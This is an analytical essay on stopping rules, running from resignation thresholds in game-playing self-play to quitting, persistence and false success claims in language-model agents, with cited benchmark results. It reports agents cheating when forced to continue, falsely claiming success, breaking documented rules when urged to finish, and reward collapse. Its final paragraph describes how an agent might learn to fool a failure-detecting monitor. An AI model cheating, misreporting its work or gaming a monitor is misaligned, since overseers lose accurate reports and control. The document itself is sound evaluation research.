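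The error rate also depends on which games are in the denominator. *OLIVAW* describes the 5% as a share of the games played out, while Braun divides by the number of games in which the program would have resigned. If a program would have resigned in half of the games played out, 5% by *OLIVAW*'s measure is 10% by Braun's.

Played-out games also supply examples of late positions that resignation would have cut off. The Othello program's developer increased the share of played-out games during training to make the program stronger in the endgame.

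Some developers set the resignation threshold by hand. *Minigo* (2019) describes a reproduction of AlphaZero that played Go on Google's cloud computers. In one long training run, the developers raised the share of games played without resignation from 5% to 20%. They later moved the threshold several times, in both directions, between about −0.85 and −0.91, which correspond to winning chances of 7.5% and 4.5%. They also changed the learning rate repeatedly and switched to a larger network during the run, so we can't tell from its results what playing more games without resignation contributed.

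### Finishing every game cheaply

KataGo, an open-source Go program, avoids the problem by never resigning in self-play. Instead, it spends less effort on lopsided games (Wu, 2020, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). Once the losing side's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5% for five turns, the program searches less before each move and keeps fewer of the positions for training.

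For most of the main run, a full search examined up to 1,000 positions and a fast one up to 200. At an estimated chance of 2.5%, the limit is halfway between them, at 600, and the program keeps 55% of the positions it would otherwise record. As the chance approaches zero, it keeps only 10%. (The printed formula would raise the search limit as the position became more hopeless, but Wu's stated aim is to finish such games faster, so this is probably a slip.)

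Wu says this takes only slightly more compute than resigning and gives cleaner, less biased labels. It removes the need to monitor for wrong resignations. Playing games to the end also provides training targets that KataGo needs, because it learns to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board, and these are unknown when a game ends in resignation.

The program does resign in the matches that decide whether a new network should replace the current one. It does so only when both networks have estimated the loser's chance of winning at below 5% on each of the last five turns, so a game can't end just because one network's estimate is too low. A wrong resignation could distort the match result, but it doesn't put a false label into the training data.

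### How many games are enough

A threshold with no observed errors may still be unsafe if it has been tested on only a few games. Braun's chess program therefore uses an upper confidence bound, a cautious estimate of the error rate that allows for chance variation in the sample. A threshold qualifies only if it has been tested on at least 100 played-out games and the 95% upper bound on its error rate is no higher than 2.5%.

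The exact bound is easy to calculate when there are no errors. If the true error rate is u, the chance of seeing none in n games is (1 − u)ⁿ. The bound is the value of u at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05

With n = 100, u is 2.95%, so even 100 games with no errors aren't enough to meet a 2.5% target. Meeting it takes 119 games with no errors, and each error increases the number needed.

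| Wrong resignations seen | Games needed for a 5% bound | Games needed for a 2.5% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 119 |
| 1 | 93 | 188 |
| 2 | 124 | 250 |

These figures count only games in which the program would have resigned. Under the exact bound, a threshold needs at least 119 such games to pass, so the 100-game minimum would have no effect. Some approximate bounds would let a threshold pass with fewer than 119.

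A sample that is just large enough will also reject many good thresholds. If a threshold is wrong 1% of the time, 119 games have only a 30% chance of containing no errors. With 600 games, the test would allow up to eight errors, and the same threshold would pass about 85% of the time.

Chess self-play can easily supply that many. Braun's program completed 3.25 million games in 817 training blocks, including about 800 played-out games per block. If 15% of those reached a given threshold, one block would provide about 119 tests of it.

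The program considers resignation thresholds from −0.99 to −0.70, or expected scores from 0.5% to 15%. It can lower the threshold immediately to resign less readily, but can raise it by only 0.01 each time it publishes a new network, so moving from the bottom of the range to the top would take at least 29 publications. It resigns only if both the position's overall value and the value of its best explored move are below the threshold, so one promising move can keep the game going.

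Despite these precautions, Braun sometimes recorded error rates above the 2.5% target. The bound describes games that have already finished, and the next network may rate positions differently. Repeated testing also adds risk, because a threshold with a true error rate of 3% has a 2.7% chance of passing 119 games without an error. That chance is small for one test but adds up over hundreds of recalibrations. A designer who needs the rate to stay below a firm limit should aim well below it.

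Braun leaves games that reach the move limit out of the error rate. This is reasonable if such games are rare. But if 100 played-out games include 4 wrong resignations, 80 real losses and 16 that hit the limit, leaving out the 16 gives an error rate of 4.8%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 20%.

### Using a holdout with language-model agents

A similar loop can arise when a language-model agent's own quits become training data. A critic trained on them will rate the situations where the agent quits as worth nothing. That rating is correct for an agent that always quits there, but it doesn't measure what the agent would earn by continuing. Gao and colleagues' adaptive reward has a related weakness, because an attempt can't show that a question is solvable if the model quits. Making the model answer in some of those attempts would help. If the model is right 20% of the time,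 as in the earlier example, going from two answers to four raises the chance of at least one success from 36% to 59%.

To set up a holdout, the software could block the quit action in a random share of episodes, so that the agent has to choose another action. A chess program's resignation rule is separate from how it chooses moves, so disabling the rule doesn't change its play. But a language model may already have written that the task is impossible, and that text will influence what it does next. The designer could return the model to the point just before it wrote this, or leave the text in place and accept that the model may not try very hard. The result partly depends on this choice.

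Telling the agent to keep working is riskier. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 cheated far more often when the software sent it back to work than when it could stop and ask for help. A holdout that forces the agent to continue could also cause cheating, and the completion check might then count those episodes as wrong quits.

This error could be large in the running example, where 18.9% of the tasks the agent abandons after 27 failures are solvable. Suppose the software makes the agent continue, and the agent eventually claims success on all the infeasible tasks. If the check passes 30% of those claims, the measured share of wrong quits in the holdout would be 43%. A designer who trusted that figure would train the agent to persist much longer. Successful continuations therefore need a stricter check than ordinary episodes, and there are usually few enough of them for a person to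 review.

A holdout adds a moderate number of steps. About a quarter of the tasks in the running example reach 27 failures, and letting a tenth of those run on to the 100-step limit raises the average from 12.9 steps per task to 14.4, an increase of 12%. Collecting enough observations is harder, because only about 2.5% of tasks provide one. Measuring the wrong-quit rate to within about seven percentage points either way would take 119 observations, which would require about 4,800 tasks. Chen and colleagues' main experiment had only about 7,200 attempts in total, so a designer with a run of that size would need a larger holdout or would have to accept a rough estimate.

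### What the continuations can tell the designer

The 5% target shouldn't carry over from Go. To keep wrong quits below 5%, the agent in the running example would have to continue for 42 failures instead of 27, which would lower its net value per task from 0.49 to 0.46. Game programs have reason to be stricter because a wrong resignation also puts a false result into the training data. An agent that quits honestly and earns 0 receives the correct reward for what it did, even if it would have succeeded by continuing.

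Comparing what the continuations gained with the steps they used is more useful, but the designer has to look at the whole continuation because its final result alone can be misleading. Suppose the agent in the running example quits after only five failures, when 70% of the remaining tasks are solvable. Letting the abandoned episodes run to the 100-step limit solves nearly all of the solvable tasks, but it wastes so many steps on the rest that the average net gain is about zero. That final result makes quitting after five failures look reasonable.

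The same records show that a better option is to continue only until the 27th failure. Counting just the successes and steps up to that point, continuing gains 0.38 per abandoned task. The agent was quitting far too early, and the designer could have learned this from the holdout without any new runs. The designer can compare every later stopping point in this way, but choosing the best of many from a small sample will make the chosen point look better than it is. A separate set of continuations would give a fairer estimate.

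### When an abandoned episode should not run on

In a board game, continuing when the agent should have quit wastes some computing. But an agent that can send messages or spend money may have quit because the next step would do harm, so disabling the quit action would remove a safeguard. For example, Davidov and colleagues used a stopping rule to halt toxic text. Letting some of the halted outputs continue, to test that rule, would deliberately generate some of the text it was meant to prevent.

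As with forced attempts, the continuation can often run on an isolated copy while the real episode ends when the agent quits, so the user doesn't have to wait for the extra work. The copy needs its own test accounts and must have no way to reach real customers or services.

Some situations are hard to copy. A simulated customer may respond differently from a real one, and a copied airline booking system won't reflect seats that other people buy in the meantime. Continuing an episode in such a copy shows only whether the agent could have succeeded in the simulation. If even a simulated continuation isn't safe, an expert can read the record of the abandoned episode and judge whether the agent should have gone on, though this judgement can't replace an observed outcome.

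The designer should decide which kinds of tasks to exclude before seeing where the agent quits. Excluding individual episodes afterwards would make the holdout unrepresentative, because the quits that look most dangerous to override may also be the most likely to be right. Even with a fixed rule, the measured error rate applies only to the tasks that remain. A low rate of wrong quits on copied code is weak evidence that the same agent quits at the right time when it handles payments.

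## Test a trained agent for stopping too late or too early

An agent's behaviour can reveal whether it stops at the wrong time, even if someone else trained it on unknown rewards. Four tests help, although any one of them alone can mislead. They need a strict completion check and a set of tasks in which every infeasible task is paired with a closely matched feasible one.

### Change the budget

The designer runs the agent on the same tasks with several step budgets, and tells the agent the budget only if it would have that information in real use. If failed runs use up each budget, however large, while successes barely increase, the agent is persisting too long. If the agent stops well short of every budget but succeeds more often when the software makes it continue, it is stopping too early.

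*UltraHorizon* (2025), a benchmark of long exploration tasks, tests models both without a step limit and with a fixed number of steps because some models submitted too early and others too late.

### Plot success against steps used

A run's final result doesn't show when the agent first had a working solution. To find that point, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (*Termination Lag*, 2026) saved a coding agent's work after every step and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version. They call the steps after the first correct version the termination lag.

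On SWE-bench Verified, the median lag in successful runs was 16 steps (35% of the run) for Qwen3-Coder and 57 steps (60%) for Laguna-XS.2. The lag was similar in newer commercial models, at 36% of the run for GPT-6 Luna and 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

Not all of this lag is over-persistence, because the agents couldn't see the hidden tests and spent about half or more of it checking their work. Of the Laguna runs that ever reached a correct version, 70% did so with the first edit. Submitting after that edit would have lost the other 30%, while continuing lost only the 5% where the agent broke its own correct code. The lag is therefore an upper limit on what better stopping could save.

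Termination lag is undefined for runs that never reach a solution. The later success rate among runs that reach a given step, described earlier, includes those runs as well.

### Compare quits on matched tasks

An agent that quits 60% of infeasible tasks is doing well if it quits only 5% of the matching feasible tasks, but it has learned nothing useful about when to quit if it quits 60% of those too. Some quits on feasible tasks may still be sensible, and a continuation holdout can estimate how many of the abandoned runs would have succeeded.

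### Compare claims with verified results

*Done, But Not Sure* scores whether an agent completes a task separately from whether it reports the result correctly. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B completed almost the same share of its simulated household tasks (40.4% and 39.9%), but Doubao completed and correctly reported 37.1%, compared with InternVL's 17.4%. A single score for both would make InternVL look much less capable, though the main difference was that it often kept going after finishing. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4 had more trouble with false reports.

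The share of failures that involve false claims also varies widely between models. In Advani's customer-service data, it was 13% for one model family and 79% for another. If verifying every run is impractical, a simple classifier based on word frequencies can be used to select runs for review. It found four to eight times as many false claims as the best language-model judge when both flagged the same share of runs, but it must be trained on verified examples from similar tasks.

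### What the results point to

| Result | Likely fault | Other explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs grow with the budget while successes barely increase | persists too long | hard tasks need a still larger budget |
| Runs end well before the limit, and forcing more steps raises success | stops too early | the extra successes aren't worth the steps |
| Work is correct long before the agent submits it | doesn't recognise success | the agent needs those steps for checking |
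| Few quits on either twin | hasn't learned to quit | the software offers no clear way to quit |
| Many quits on both twins | quits too readily | the feasible twins are too hard for this agent |
| Many more claims than verified successes | claims success too early | the check rejects correct work |

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent attempts 100 feasible tasks and an infeasible version of each, first with a limit of 50 steps and then with a limit of 100.

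| Invented result | Feasible, limit 50 | Feasible, limit 100 | Infeasible, limit 50 | Infeasible, limit 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 58 | 61 | 0 | 0 |
| False claim of success | 22 | 24 | 30 | 38 |
| Quit | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Hit the limit | 18 | 13 | 66 | 57 |
| Average steps | 24 | 33 | 43 | 78 |

Half of the test tasks are infeasible, so the designer has to reweight the results to match real use. If 20% of real tasks are infeasible, raising the limit adds 14.2 steps per task and solves 2.4 more tasks per hundred, or about 590 steps for each extra success. If a success is worth 50 steps, as in the running example, the agent persists far too long. The three extra successes in the test could be due to chance, but even ten would take about 180 steps each.

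The agent also claims success falsely and almost never quits. With the same reweighting, 35% of its claims are false at the higher limit and 34% at the lower one. Lowering the limit would therefore save steps but barely change the share of claims that are false.

### Ask the agent whether it will finish

The designer can also ask an agent partway through whether it expects to finish. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, did this with GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B, on four kinds of task:

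- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with a budget of 2,500 tokens.
- Search-R1, questions that require searching for several facts, with a budget of 3,500 tokens.
- SWE-bench, with up to 160 turns per run and a token budget based on each model's typical use.
- Warehouse, a simulated business that must reach a cash target within limits on time, spending and storage.

Each model first worked through the tasks without a budget constraint. The researchers then replayed each record up to a given turn and asked the same model how much more it would need to finish. The model could give a range or answer "impossible". Because the model made its estimates during a replay, the tokens it used for them didn't count toward the task's total.

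In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it, and weaker models were more optimistic. On runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Skill at a task was only weakly correlated (about 0.35) with judging its feasibility well.

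### False aborts and false continues

Lin and colleagues then calculated what would happen if each run stopped at the model's first "impossible". The errors under this rule are stopping a run that would have succeeded (a false abort) and continuing a run that will fail (a false continue).

As with false quits, neither error is necessarily a bad decision, because both depend on how the run turns out.

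Stopping at the first "impossible" saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These averages combine very different results.

| Task | Tokens saved on failed runs, lowest to highest model | False aborts, five models together |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0–19% | 2 |
| Sokoban | 11–48% | 15 |
| SWE-bench | 7–51% | 0 |
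| Warehouse | 42–91% | 545 |

The last column counts individual estimates, and one run can contain several false aborts. Warehouse accounts for 97% of the false aborts. It has no natural definition of success, so the researchers chose targets and limits after the runs finished so that half would count as successes and half as failures. They set the spending and storage limits for each successful run at no more than 20% above what it had used, so a model could easily mistake a successful run for a hopeless one.

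GPT-5.2 made 176 false aborts in Warehouse. Each run supplied about ten estimates, so the false aborts must have come from at least 18 of its 64 successful runs. The rule would therefore have stopped at least 28% of the runs that were going to succeed.

The reported false-abort rates, from 2.2% to 6.6%, are probably too low because their denominators seem to include estimates from failed runs. The paper defines the rates as a share of estimates from successful runs only. But Qwen3 solved just 9 of 128 Sokoban puzzles and averaged about 11 turns per run, yet its Sokoban denominator is 1,038 estimates.

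On SWE-bench, the rule saved tokens with no false aborts observed. But the test used at most 512 of the 712 to 3,715 estimates available for each model, so it may have missed some false aborts.

### Training a model to estimate feasibility

Lin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B to make these estimates on simpler Sokoban puzzles. At first, it judged feasibility correctly only 25.5% of the time. Training it to imitate correct answers raised this to about 90%, which suggests that it could already make the judgement and mainly needed to learn how to express it.

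Estimating how many tokens remained was harder. After imitation and reinforcement learning, the model's range contained the true number in 47% of feasible cases, up from 10.5%. Training on wider ranges raised this share above 90% but made the estimates much less precise.

Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage taught the model to answer "impossible" every time. A correct "impossible" earned only 0.2, while a narrow, correct range could earn up to 1.8. But the untrained model averaged 0.02, while always answering "impossible" averaged 0.10 on a test set where half the cases were impossible. As in abstention collapse, the model settled on the easy reward before it had learned to earn the larger one.

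The skill didn't transfer well either. Models trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17–36% of their reward. These models were trained only to make estimates, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent with better estimates would stop at better times.

### When an agent commits too early

An agent can also settle on a wrong interpretation early and keep working from it, so its run length looks normal. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for signs of this in Llama-3.1-70B's activations. They ran the model ten times on each of 100 questions and compared the activations across runs at the fourth step.

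Runs with more similar activations also varied less in length, partly because the model had found the same evidence in each. But the activations were about as similar on questions the model consistently got wrong (0.93 on average) as on those it usually got right (0.90). Prompting the model to commit to a strategy didn't improve accuracy. Agreement between repeated runs therefore can't show that an agent had enough evidence to stop.

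### Is the reward to blame?

An agent that persists too long in these tests may have learned to do so from its reward. But it may also have learned the habit by imitation, be following its instructions, or be overestimating its abilities. The software around the agent may also keep sending it back to work.

In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) show that imitation training, without rewards, can change when an agent stops. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B on another model's records of working at a computer terminal, varying only how much of each record they included. Training on only the first 4,000 tokens of each record made the agent stop too early. Raising the limit from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens lengthened successful runs from 10.8 to 12.7 rounds without producing more successes.

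Dang and colleagues interpret the longer runs as over-persistence, but this evidence is modest because those runs may have included harder tasks. The model they imitated may also have learned its behavior from rewards, so imitation can pass on a reward's effects.

Instructions and software can change when an agent stops, with no further training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave four models tasks that they couldn't complete without breaking a documented rule. Telling the models to finish, and reminding them when they tried to stop, raised the share of runs that broke a rule from 29.2% to 58.3%. The experiment changed the instructions and the software together, so it doesn't separate their effects. Even in the comparison runs, the models received instructions from the software to keep working until the task was complete.

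Even if a prompt strongly affects how long an agent persists, the reward may still be a cause, because earlier training may have taught the model to follow such instructions too readily. Lee and colleagues don't claim that persistence caused by prompts is the same as persistence caused by training.

An agent that wrongly believes it has a 70% chance of success may be right to continue, given that belief. To distinguish poor self-knowledge from poor decisions, the designer could record the agent's estimate before each decision and compare it with what the agent does. If the agent continues while its estimates are high and wrong, better estimates may help. If it continues after estimating almost no chance, the problem is how it acts on the estimate. BAGEN can't distinguish these cases, because it asked about budgets that the agents hadn't been given when they did the work.

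To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would train copies of one starting model on the same tasks with the same software and change only the reward. Gao and colleagues did this for short factual questions, and the choice of reward determined whether the models still abstained. Ye and colleagues did something similar with agents that could make up to 20 tool calls, and their reward for efficiency sharply reduced the number of runs that used all 20. So rewards can change when a model stops, but these results don't show that rewards caused any particular agent's stopping errors.

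No one seems to have published the same comparison on long tasks, some of them infeasible, with a quit action available. A designer who can't retrain the agent can still change its prompt and software. If that removes the error, the fix is easy, whatever first caused the error. If the error remains after every reasonable change, training is a more likely cause, and copies of the agent saved after each training stage could show when the error first appeared.

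### Why a detector doesn't change the habit

A designer can also leave the agent unchanged and add a detector that ends runs likely to fail. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple probes to predict failure from an agent's activations during its first six rounds. They tested three small models on a crafting game and a shopping site.

With thresholds meant to keep 90% of successful runs, the detector saved between 24.7% and 60.2% of the generated tokens, depending on the model and task. In the best case, tokens per success fall by about 56%, since (1 − 0.602) / 0.9 is 0.44. But the detector also stops one in ten runs that would have succeeded, and that loss may matter more than the saved tokens.

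False aborts accumulate because a successful run has to pass every check. If two checks each stop 2% of successful runs, together they stop 2% if they stop the same runs, but 4% if they stop different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore chose the thresholds for all six checks together, based on how many successful runs passed the whole sequence.

The detector saves computation by ending runs from outside, as Liang and colleagues' StopLoss monitor does. It doesn't change the agent's weights, so the agent will persist as long as before if the designer switches the detector off. A detector can only shorten runs, so it can't help an agent that quits too early. The designer also has to switch it off during the budget test, or the run lengths will partly depend on the detector.

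If training continues with the detector switched on, the agent may adapt to it. If aborted runs earn 0, they are scored as failures, so the agent could learn to submit sooner. It could also learn to produce activity that the detector rates as promising, even if it gets no closer to finishing the task.
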